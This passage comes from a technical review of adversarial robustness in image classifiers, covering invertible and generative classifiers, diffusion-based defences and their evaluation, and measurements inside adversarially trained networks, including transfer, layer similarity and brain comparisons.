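Widening the bottleneck raised clean accuracy by more than 30 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 2.3. Under attack, the network with the widest bottleneck kept 15% of its correct answers, while the one with the narrowest kept 20%. Stevinson and colleagues see the table as evidence against the idea that bottlenecks make networks fragile just by reducing their capacity, because accuracy on damaged images rose along with clean accuracy while robust accuracy hardly changed. But the table is also evidence against overlap in the final layer being the main reason these networks are easy to fool, because removing most of that overlap barely improved robust accuracy.

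Features may still overlap in the earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change, or the networks may rely on brittle patterns in the images. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. An attack exploits whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation, and they expect superposition to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

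## Classifiers built to keep or model the whole input

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier with an invertible encoder, which let them check how much of the retained information affects the classifier's decision.

### An invertible classifier

An invertible layer splits the numbers it receives into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

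$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b + g(a)$$

where $g$ is a small network of any kind. Since $a$ comes out unchanged, one can compute $g(a)$ again and subtract it from $b'$ to recover $b$. The next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. However many layers there are, the output has as many numbers as the input, and the input follows exactly from the output.

Jacobsen and colleagues used one network output per class as a logit, 10 for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit and ignores all the other outputs, so it discards information only in this last step. Keeping all the information until then did little harm to accuracy. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for a standard 18-layer network and 24.7% for a 50-layer one.

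They then mixed pairs of images. They took the logits $z_s$ from image A and the remaining outputs $z_n$ from image B, and ran the network backwards:

$$x' = F^{-1}\big(z_s^{A},\; z_n^{B}\big)$$

The new image has exactly the same logits as A, so the classifier gives it A's label with the same confidence. But on both MNIST and ImageNet, it looked like B to a person. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in an ordinary 152-layer network that wasn't invertible. They adjusted images by gradient descent until their logits nearly matched those of an unrelated picture, and the images kept their own content.

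The swap replaces nearly everything a person can see in A, so it is not a small perturbation of A. Compared with B, the new image is like an adversarial example in that it keeps B's content and gets the wrong label, but nothing limits how far it is from B. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 could not simply carry out the swap.

In a toy example of this difference, the inputs are points in 100 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres, with radius 1 or 10, and the task is to name the sphere. A classifier that computes the radius from the first 99 coordinates gets essentially every point right, because leaving out one coordinate hardly changes the computed radius. But increasing the ignored coordinate alone can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. This move is at least 9 units long, so an attacker limited to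 small perturbations can't use it.

### Class evidence that training leaves unused

The invertible network loses nothing, so the information that the image carries about its label $y$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

Cross-entropy training increases only the first term. Once the logits identify the label on the training data, the second term is zero and the first can't increase further. But $z_n$ may still contain plenty of evidence about the label, as long as that evidence only repeats what the logits already give. On MNIST, the network's decision ignored $z_n$, yet a separate classifier trained on $z_n$ alone got 0.34% of test images wrong, slightly fewer than the 0.39% for the logits.

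Jacobsen and colleagues changed the loss to force this evidence into the logits. They train a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, and train the main network to make that classifier fail while keeping its own logits accurate. Another loss term pushes the numbers in $z_n$ towards independent Gaussian noise. They prove that if $z_n$ contains no information about the label, the logits keep all of the input's information about it. This also holds on altered data, provided that the alteration doesn't make $z_n$ more informative about the label.

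In practice, $z_n$ kept a good deal of information about the digit. The second classifier's error on MNIST rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, so it still got 72% of digits right, when guessing would give about 10%. The theorem's main condition therefore doesn't hold for the trained network. Even so, replacing $z_n$ now changed the style of the handwriting but not the digit.

They also trained networks on digits with a giveaway and tested them without it. In one version, the position of a single extra pixel gave the class during training, and the test images lacked that pixel. In the other, each class had its own background texture, which they shuffled for the test. The table gives the error on the altered test images:

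| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 points comes from comparing the last row with the first, which differ in architecture as well as loss. With the architecture fixed, the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 points. This is decent evidence that a classifier depends less on one shortcut when its logits have to carry more of the class evidence. Jacobsen and colleagues didn't test small perturbations, so their results are little evidence about those. Some of the extra class evidence could well be non-robust features, and a classifier that uses them would be easier to attack. A network can also be fragile even if it keeps all the information in its input, like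 the invertible encoder that stretched one of its inputs.

### Budgets large enough to change the digit

Adversarial training carries the opposite risk. It teaches a network to give the same answer for every change within the perturbation budget, and some of those changes may alter the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where they do.

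For a given image, let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters its correct label. A classifier that keeps the original label beyond $\varepsilon^*$ must be wrong about the altered image. If it keeps that label only up to $\varepsilon^*$, it may still fail on changes that are larger by the chosen norm but mean nothing to people, such as shifting the whole picture by one pixel. Avoiding both errors would require a distance that puts every image with the same label closer than any image with a different label. Such a distance would make it possible to classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example, so finding it is as hard as solving the original problem.

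Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. Their program compared a test digit with slightly shifted and rotated images of other digits, picked the closest match, and changed the test digit towards it. They limited how much any pixel could change for 100 digits, and kept the number of changed pixels small for another 100. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unmodified, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

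The program succeeded on 55% of digits when it could change a few pixels completely, and it needed to change about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded on 21%, and with a limit of 0.4, on 37%. Hand editing succeeded 88% of the time at the 0.4 limit.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. Agreement is lower at 0.3 because only alterations that changed people's labels count, and smaller ones are less likely to change a classifier's label too. The percentages rest on a few dozen images at most, but every robust model they tried agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. When they trained a series of networks at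 different budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget grew.

One network tested has a formal proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, which is consistent with the proof. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but changes of up to 0.4 per pixel can turn one digit into another.

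This matters for judging encoders that discard information, because they could score well at a huge budget by failing to respond to real changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 perturbations of 25/255 that reliably mislead people and others of 32/255 that turn one class into another. They suspect that defences trained at 32/255 are already too invariant. Scores at 8/255 are probably affected much less.

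### Classifying by explaining the image

A generative classifier uses the whole input in a different way. It has a model of what the images of each class look like, which gives the probability $p(x \mid y)$ of seeing image $x$ if the class is $y$. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each class:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

If all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class $y$ with the largest $p(x \mid y)$. It has to evaluate the model once per class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes.

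The argument that generative classifiers are robust is much like that of Xie and colleagues. An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier by forging only the patterns it relies on, but a generative classifier has to account for every pixel. If an attacker gives a cat the fur texture of a dog, the dog model still assigns low probability to the ears, whiskers and pose. In the simplest case, each class has one typical image, and the log-probability falls with the squared distance from it. The classifier then picks the nearest typical image, as their ideal classifier picks the nearest codeword.

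But the decision depends only on the comparison between classes, and a very precise pattern can dominate that comparison. In the earlier example with two measurements, based on the analysis by Ilyas and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relied mainly on a precise but easily reversed measurement. Applying Bayes' theorem to a perfect model of both classes gives the same classifier, because the brittle pattern is really present in the data and a perfect model includes it.

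### Early generative classifiers

The idea first looked promising on digits. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) recount in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* that Lukas Schott and colleagues modelled $p(x \mid y)$ with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short random code and rebuild the image from it. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), uses one such model per digit and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. It withstood attacks on MNIST better than ordinary classifiers did, and a second group supported the finding in 2019.

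Tramèr and colleagues included ABS in their test with relabelled digits. If its models had captured what people see in a digit, its labels should have changed when people's did. Its labels matched people's on 14% of the altered digits at a budget of 0.3 and 18% at 0.4, well below the undefended network. A variant called Binary-ABS, which first turns every pixel black or white, had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, but its labels matched people's on only 8% of the relabelled digits. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so this rounding undoes many changes smaller than 0.5 whatever classifier follows it. Some of the variant's robustness therefore probably comes from the rounding rather than from modelling digits.

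In 2020, Ethan Fetaya and colleagues pointed out another problem, which arises with photographs. A model trained to assign its training images the highest possible probability may make little use of the class. Rough arithmetic suggests why. A good model of CIFAR-10 needs about 3 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or around 9,200 bits in total. Knowing which of ten equally common classes the image belongs to can save at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, on average. A model can therefore do very well on its training objective while getting nearly everything about the classes wrong. Later researchers added a term to the objective that rewards telling the classes apart. According to Chen, Inouye and Gao, this raises accuracy but makes the model worse at generating images, so the classifier loses part of the ability that was supposed to distinguish it from ordinary classifiers.

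A detailed model doesn't guarantee a stable score either. Chen, Inouye and Gao built a classifier from an image generator that represents a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, from coarse to fine. Adding slight noise to the generator's internal representation of an image changed 69% of the tokens and shifted the estimated probabilities, though the pictures reconstructed with and without the noise looked almost identical. Averaging over several noisy copies improved the classifier's accuracy.

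### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models led to much higher reported robustness. In training, a researcher adds Gaussian noise $n$ to an image at a random noise level $t$, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image $x_t$. Many diffusion models also receive the class as an input. Such a model can classify an image by trying every class in turn:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[w_t\,\big\| n_\theta(x_t, t, y) - n \big\|_2^2\Big]$$

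Here $n_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. The network should predict the noise slightly better when given the right class. The average error also gives a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$, which connects the rule to Bayes' theorem.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, argue that a good enough diffusion model would make this classifier extremely robust. They derive the best possible diffusion model for a fixed set of images and report 100% robust accuracy for the classifier built from it. However, that set includes the test images. The classifier compares an attacked image with stored examples from each class, including the original image, which is correctly labeled and at most 8/255 away. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about robustness on new images.

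The trained diffusion classifier scored 35.94% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adjusting each image before classifying it raised the score to 75.67%, and this combination is the robust diffusion classifier, or RDC. The adjustment takes five steps, each moving the image in the direction that lowers the model's noise-prediction error when the model is given no class, so that the image becomes more typical of images in general. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255.

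The table compares several methods that they tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The times are for a single consumer graphics card:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% | 0.01 |
| Likelihood computed by integration | 95.04% | 0.00% | 15.78 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 9.76 |
| RDC, scoring all classes at once | 89.85% | 75.67% | 1.43 |

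RDC's lead over the adversarially trained network is about 24 of the 512 images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, with 256 images and a budget of 4/255, RDC scored 58.40% and the best adversarially trained network scored 56.64%, a difference well within sampling error.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the attack was strong enough. To differentiate through the adjustment, an attacker needs second derivatives, and computing them for five steps took more memory than Chen and colleagues had. So they used the substitute gradient from Athalye and colleagues, which treats the adjustment as if it had returned its input. For a version with a single adjustment step, they could compute the exact gradient, and it made almost no difference (69.53% against 69.92%). The substitute is also more plausible here than for defences that redraw the whole picture, because the adjustment is small. But it may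 still work less well for five steps than for one.

Some of the other attacks look ineffective. One bends the image slightly by moving pixels around. It lowered the accuracy of networks adversarially trained against pixel changes to about 5% or less, but left the diffusion classifier at its clean accuracy of 93.55%. Another tries to make the image's class scores match those of a picture from a different class, and RDC scored 90.04% under it, slightly above its clean accuracy. These results may mean that the defence is very good or that the attacks aren't working.

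RobustBench's rules exclude both RDC's random noise and its adjustment loop, so the leaderboard provides no independent check of RDC's robustness. The computation required also makes diffusion classifiers harder for others to test. Huang and colleagues noted in 2026 that running the model for every class limits full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet. The token-based classifier of Chen, Inouye and Gao came within one point of a diffusion classifier's clean accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with 89 times less computation, but it didn't show the same robustness to ordinary changes in the type of image.

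### How much comes from the noise

A diffusion classifier models the whole image, and it also adds heavy noise to it. The example with two measurements shows why the noise could matter more than the modeling. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both measurements and build the generative classifier for the noisy values. The precise measurement used to vary by only 0.05, so the noise swamps it, and its weight falls from 40 times that of the other measurement to about half. An attacker now has to move an average cat by 0.94 instead of 0.125, but accuracy on clean inputs drops from 98.7% to about 85%. The classifier models its input as well as before, but the noise has made the brittle pattern unusable.

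The measured results fit this account fairly well. The classifier in the table that computes likelihoods by integration also uses a diffusion-type model of each class. It tries to compute the likelihood of the clean image itself, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero, so modelling the whole input is evidently not enough to make a classifier robust.

Training on noisy images isn't enough to make a classifier robust either. Chen and colleagues kept the architecture and noisy inputs of one of their diffusion networks but trained it to minimise cross-entropy, so it learned to separate the classes without having to predict the noise. It classified 82.48% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. They suggest that having to remove noise forces a network to learn robust features in a way that separating classes doesn't. This is the best evidence that learning to model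 images itself contributes to robustness, although it comes from a single training run described in an appendix.

Noise also supplies the formal guarantees. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first prove that a diffusion classifier's output can change only at a limited rate, because its score is an average over Gaussian noise. The resulting guarantee is weak. It can never cover an $\ell_2$ radius above 0.39, and it averaged 0.156 in their tests. They then turned to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class wins a share of at least $p_A$ of the votes and no other class gets more than $p_B$, then no perturbation shorter than

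$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is about 0.58.

This formula holds for any classifier, generative or not. A better model helps only by assigning the correct class to a larger share of noisy images. With a diffusion classifier adapted to noisy inputs, Chen and colleagues certified 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1. The original smoothing method, with an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images, certified 61%, 43% and 23% at the same radii. Removing the noise with a diffusion model and then applying an ordinary classifier reached 73.8% at 0.25, using extra training data. Most of the guarantee is therefore available without a generative classifier, though using one adds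 to it. Certifying a single image with the diffusion classifier takes 100 million to a billion network evaluations. Even a radius of 1 does not cover the usual test, which allows a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74.

Diffusion models can also clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it, but the randomness in this method, called purification, can make it look more robust than it is. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. Its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks suited such a defence, and attacks with full gradients reduced the figure to about 46%, including 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024). *Towards Understanding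 the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, let the attacker know the random draws. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, robust accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% when PGD averaged its gradients over the randomness, and 23.7% when the draws were fixed and known. A real attacker wouldn't know the draws, but fixing them isolates the purifier's own effect. Yuezhang and Wei also found that purified images were farther from the originals than the attacked images had been. The remaining protection came from compression. With the draws fixed, the purifier mapped nearby images to outputs that were closer together, and the more it did so, the higher the robust accuracy. This protection is specific to small-norm attacks, and *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for DiffPure under an attack that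 makes smooth, broad changes without a norm limit.

RDC's adjustment step raises the same concern. Chen and colleagues tested two versions in front of an ordinary classifier, one that averages over all noise levels at each step and one that picks a single level at random. Both move the image in the same direction on average, but robust accuracy was 2.34% with averaging and 71.68% with random levels. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness really does smooth out the classifier's weak spots, and that they had accounted for it by averaging gradients over 100 draws. That argument is less convincing given Yuezhang and Wei's finding that, for DiffPure, averaged gradients had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the best attack.

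The choice matters much less in front of the diffusion classifier. When the model scores each class separately, the result is 73.24% with averaging and 80.07% with random levels. Random noise levels can therefore account for about 7 points of the rise from 35.94%. The rest comes from the adjustment itself, and that gain is only as reliable as the substitute gradient used in the attack.

Huang and colleagues ran a simpler test that avoids both problems. They trained a linear probe on the internal representation of a frozen diffusion model, with the noise fixed and no adjustment step, so an attacker could use ordinary gradients. The probe resisted small perturbations better than an ordinarily trained network, but they concluded that diffusion representations still need adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

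## Measurements inside networks that are already robust

Most of the experiments so far changed a network's training data, labels or design and then measured its robustness. Other researchers start with a network that adversarial training has already made robust and compare its representation with an ordinary network's. These comparisons can only show a correlation, because adversarial training caused both the robustness and the change in the representation, so a richer representation could be a by-product that doesn't contribute to robustness. They can still rule out strong claims. For example, if robust networks kept less information about their input than ordinary ones, then keeping more could not be a requirement for robustness.

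### Recovering an image from its representation

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) compares an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. Both sorted photographs into nine broad animal classes. The robust network, trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, classified 92.4% of clean images correctly and 81.9% under a PGD attack with that budget. The ordinary network classified 98.0% of clean images correctly and 4.7% under the same attack. Each network turns about 150,000 pixel values into a representation $R$ of 2,048 numbers.

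They took a source image $s$ and a target image $t$, and used gradient descent to change the source until its representation matched the target's:

$$\min_{x}\;\big\|R(t) - R(x)\big\|_2 \qquad \text{starting from } x = s$$

With the robust network, the altered source came to look like the target whatever the starting image, even if it was random noise. With the ordinary network, the search also found a close match, but the altered image often still looked like the source. Jacobsen and colleagues had seen much the same in their ordinary 152-layer network.

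The robust network's reconstructions also resembled the target when the target was a structured random pattern or a photograph from a class outside the training data. This is fairly good evidence that the network's representation keeps information that is unnecessary for its task.

But this search is very close to an adversarial attack, since it looks for a change to one image that produces the representation of another. A robust network should resist small changes of that kind because of how it was trained. To test whether this fully explains the resemblance, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move the source image. They found close matches within a short distance for the ordinary network, but for the robust one only when the limit was much larger than the training budget, so the resemblance isn't only a result of the stability that training directly enforced.

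The ordinary network's failure is harder to interpret. Because the search allows any arrangement of pixels, it first finds a faint pattern that no camera would produce. The network may still have the information that tells one real photograph from another. Earlier methods reconstructed images from ordinary networks by restricting the search to natural-looking pictures or by training a second network. Engstrom and colleagues correctly object that these aids add information of their own, but a search without them partly measures how fragile the network is.

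*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* applies the same idea to human perception. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces the same response in a network as a natural input does. People usually couldn't recognise metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks, whether or not the networks had trained on labels. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise them, so each network seems to ignore its own set of changes. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, note that people find metamers from robust networks easier to recognise.

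### Easier to invert, with less information

The Fisher information results of Terzi and colleagues seem to contradict these findings, because robust networks carry less information about the input by that measure. A toy case whose representation is a single number shows how both can hold.

Suppose an image has two parts, $x_1$, which people can see, and $x_2$, a faint pattern that they can't. An ordinary network computes $z = x_1 + 100\,x_2$, and a robust one computes $z = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$. The target image has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $z = 1$ in both networks. The search starts from a blank image, with both parts at zero.

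Gradient descent changes each part in proportion to its weight. In the ordinary network, it reaches $z = 1$ when $x_1$ is about 0.0001 and $x_2$ is about 0.01, so the "reconstruction" is a blank image with an invisible pattern. In the robust network, it stops when $x_1$ is about 0.99 and $x_2$ is about 0.10, which is close to the target.

If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to $z$, the total Fisher information about the image is the sum of the squared weights, which is 10,001 for the ordinary network and 1.01 for the robust one. The robust network carries about a ten-thousandth as much information but still gives the better picture. Nearly all of the ordinary network's Fisher information is about the faint pattern.

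Real networks have no such noise once training is over, so Terzi and colleagues borrow it from training. Ordinary training updates the weights from small random batches of images, which makes them jitter. They define the effective information as the part that survives when the weights carry a suitable amount of random noise, and they use the approximation

$$I_{\text{eff}}(x;z) \approx H(x) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{(2\pi e)^k}{|F|}\Big]$$

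where $|F|$ is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and $k$ is the number of dimensions. In one dimension, cutting the Fisher information by a factor of 10,000 costs about 6.6 bits. A detail can therefore remain in the exact values of a representation, where a patient search can find it, and still be too faint for the final layer to use.

The argument has a gap because adversarial training limits the largest eigenvalue of the sensitivity matrix, while the determinant depends on all the eigenvalues. To support the argument, Terzi and colleagues measured the network's weights, not its representation. They found that an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network tolerated more noise in its weights as the training budget grew.

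They also found that disturbing the robust network's weights once, before starting the search, gave better reconstructions and cut the number of steps from roughly 8,000 to 200, even though the representation they were trying to match was the same. Reconstruction quality therefore depends a good deal on the search, and a sharper picture does not prove that a network has kept more information.

### Transfer to new tasks

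Transfer is a more practical test of richness. The researcher trains a linear probe on the encoder's output for a different task and measures accuracy on unperturbed inputs. High accuracy means the representation holds features the new task needs, in a form a linear layer can use.

Terzi and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 encoders, also retraining the normalisation step just before the final layer. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers:

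| Encoder trained on | New task | Robust encoder | Ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 35.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.34% | 36.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.47% | 80.18% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 84.72% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 76.90% | 50.46% |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 35.91% | 53.58% |
| ImageNet | Car models | 40.47% | 50.12% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.25% | 88.39% |

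The robust encoder did better on tasks unlike the original task, and the ordinary encoder did better on tasks similar to it. The dog photographs come from ImageNet.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, got a more favourable result. With frozen encoders, robust networks had higher average accuracy than standard ones on all 12 datasets, though on some by only a fraction of a point. On car models, where Terzi and colleagues had found robust networks 10 points behind, the robust encoder reached 51.35% accuracy and the standard one 44.54%.

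The training budget probably explains much of the difference. Terzi and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 for ImageNet. Salman and colleagues chose the best budget for each dataset. For most datasets, it was about a tenth of the budgets of 1 and 3 that suited CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Choosing a budget for each dataset gives the robust networks an extra setting to tune, but the researchers selected it on separate training runs so that luck would not inflate the result.

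Salman and colleagues explain the pattern with a task in which two classes differ in a single pixel, by an amount $\delta$. If $\delta$ is smaller than the training budget, adversarial training teaches the encoder to ignore the difference that separates the classes. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because its images have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network. Each pixel becomes a block of about 7 by 7, which makes the $\ell_2$ distance between two images about 7 times as large. When they shrank every dataset to CIFAR-10's resolution and then enlarged it again, the training budget had much the same effect across datasets.

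Adversarial training seems to trade fine features for coarse ones, and whether the result is "richer" depends on which of them the next task needs. The choice of encoder matters much less if it can keep learning. When Salman and colleagues retrained the entire network on each new task, starting from a robust network raised accuracy by at most 3 points and made no significant difference on several datasets. Terzi and colleagues saw the same with SVHN, where the robust CIFAR-100 encoder's 15-point lead shrank to 0.03 points (96.63% against 96.60%) once the encoder was retrained.

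As Salman and colleagues widened the networks, ordinary encoders stopped improving or got worse, but robust encoders kept improving up to four times the usual width. This would make sense if robust networks need more room for the same features, which is also how Gorton and Lewis interpret their sparse-autoencoder measurements.

None of these figures measures robustness on the new task. Terzi and colleagues prove that a linear final layer can't increase the total Fisher information, and conclude that a classifier built on robust features will be robust too. That follows only if the new classes lie far enough apart in the representation. If two bird species have nearly the same representation, even a small change in an image's representation can make the classifier mistake one species for the other.

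### Similarity between layers

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared all the layers of a network with one another. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from the same set of images in two layers. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted, then

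$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

In ordinary networks, the layers formed blocks, with high similarity inside a block and low similarity outside it. In adversarially trained networks, the blocks almost disappeared, and even distant layers were similar. This held on CIFAR-10 and on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Larger training budgets strengthened the effect, while making the network ten times as wide changed it little. The internal representations of robust and ordinary networks with the same design had very little in common.

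Cianfarani and colleagues interpret the long-range similarity as a lack of specialisation, with later layers adding less that is new. If so, a robust network may build fewer distinct features than its depth allows, and its representations would be poorer in that sense. But CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. Other researchers had already found that it can fail to detect the removal of components that matter for accuracy, so two layers with a high score may still differ in the features a classifier relies on.

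They also compared the networks' representations of clean and attacked images. In ordinary networks, these were similar in the early layers (up to a third of the way through for the ImageNet subsets) and almost unrelated by the end. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw the same pattern with their linear probes, but their defence failed, which is a reason not to treat those early layers as robust. In adversarially trained networks, the representations stayed similar until about the last ten layers.

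Those last layers also overfit. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked test images. From about the thirtieth pass through the data, its loss on attacked validation images rose while its training loss kept falling. Over that period, the later layers changed a lot while the early ones stayed about the same. A measurement on the final representation of a robust network can therefore depend on when training stopped.

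### When stability and accuracy disagree

A robust network's representation should move little under attack. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this movement in 48 small networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 trained against one of three attacks at one of five perturbation budgets, with three runs of each combination.

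Each attack takes a single step along the gradient. The first is FGSM, the second scales the gradient to a fixed $\ell_2$ length, and the third scales it so that the most sensitive pixel changes by the full budget and the others change less. Ismalej and colleagues compared clean and attacked digits in a three-dimensional map of the last hidden layer. They measured how far each digit had moved relative to the typical distance between digits, and how often its clean version was still among its ten nearest neighbours.

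The third group looked the most robust at the larger budgets when they scored each network under the attack it had trained on, but it was the least stable by the measurements of movement. At the largest budget, only 30% of its attacked digits still had their clean version nearby, on average over the three attacks.

Most of this conflict comes from giving the networks tests of unequal difficulty. The table has the figures for the largest budget, 32/255 for the first and third attacks and an $\ell_2$ length of 2 for the second:

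| Attack used in training | Average $\ell_2$ length of that attack | Accuracy lost under that attack | Accuracy lost under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.63 | 32.6 points | 32.6 points |
| Fixed $\ell_2$ length | 1.50 | 39.8 points | 41.2 points |
| Scaled to the largest pixel | 0.64 | 17.3 points | 72.1 points |

The third attack barely changes the image. Under FGSM, accuracy ranks the three groups in the same order as stability does, as it also does at the next two smaller budgets. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the choice of attack causes the disagreement, and they recommend reporting geometry alongside accuracy.

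The two measures still don't change in proportion. Under FGSM at the largest budget, the third group's representations moved 28% less than an ordinary network's, but the group lost only 16% less accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the distance an image's representation moves doesn't indicate whether it moved towards another class.

Measuring geometry doesn't solve the problem of weak attacks either. The displacement depends on the perturbation that the attack finds, so a network with masked gradients would look stable as well as accurate. This is a concern here because FGSM training performed best, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training can leave a network defenceless against PGD at larger budgets. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small networks and used only single-step attacks.

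### Comparisons with brain recordings

People can describe a photograph in great detail, even after perturbations that make a classifier mislabel it. The visual system therefore seems to show that a representation can be both rich and robust, and researchers have checked whether robust networks resemble it.

One way to compare the effective dimension of neural responses is to rank their directions by variance. The variance of the $n$th direction often falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means fewer effective dimensions. With $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth direction has 1% of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it has 10%. Theory suggests that a system is less sensitive to small perturbations when $\alpha$ is close to 1 or larger. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found exponents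 of at least 1 in the primary visual cortex of mice and macaques, and found that more robust networks matched the macaque data better. This is some evidence against the idea that spreading variance over more dimensions makes networks more robust, at least for representations like those in an early visual area.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked neurons in a macaque's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. PGD needs gradients, which can't be obtained from a brain, so they fitted a network to the recordings and ran PGD on that. They then showed the resulting images to the monkey and refitted the network to the neurons' responses, repeating the process over six days. To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided each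 change in response by the usual variation across clean images.

The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger than measured, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model and were still improving. At an $\ell_2$ length of 10, the attacks could alter a picture from a category that a site hardly responded to so that the site responded more strongly than it did to its preferred category. If the monkey's recognition is more robust than a network's, stable individual neurons are unlikely to be the reason. The study didn't test whether the monkey would have misidentified the altered pictures, and many slightly unstable neurons could still support a stable decision.

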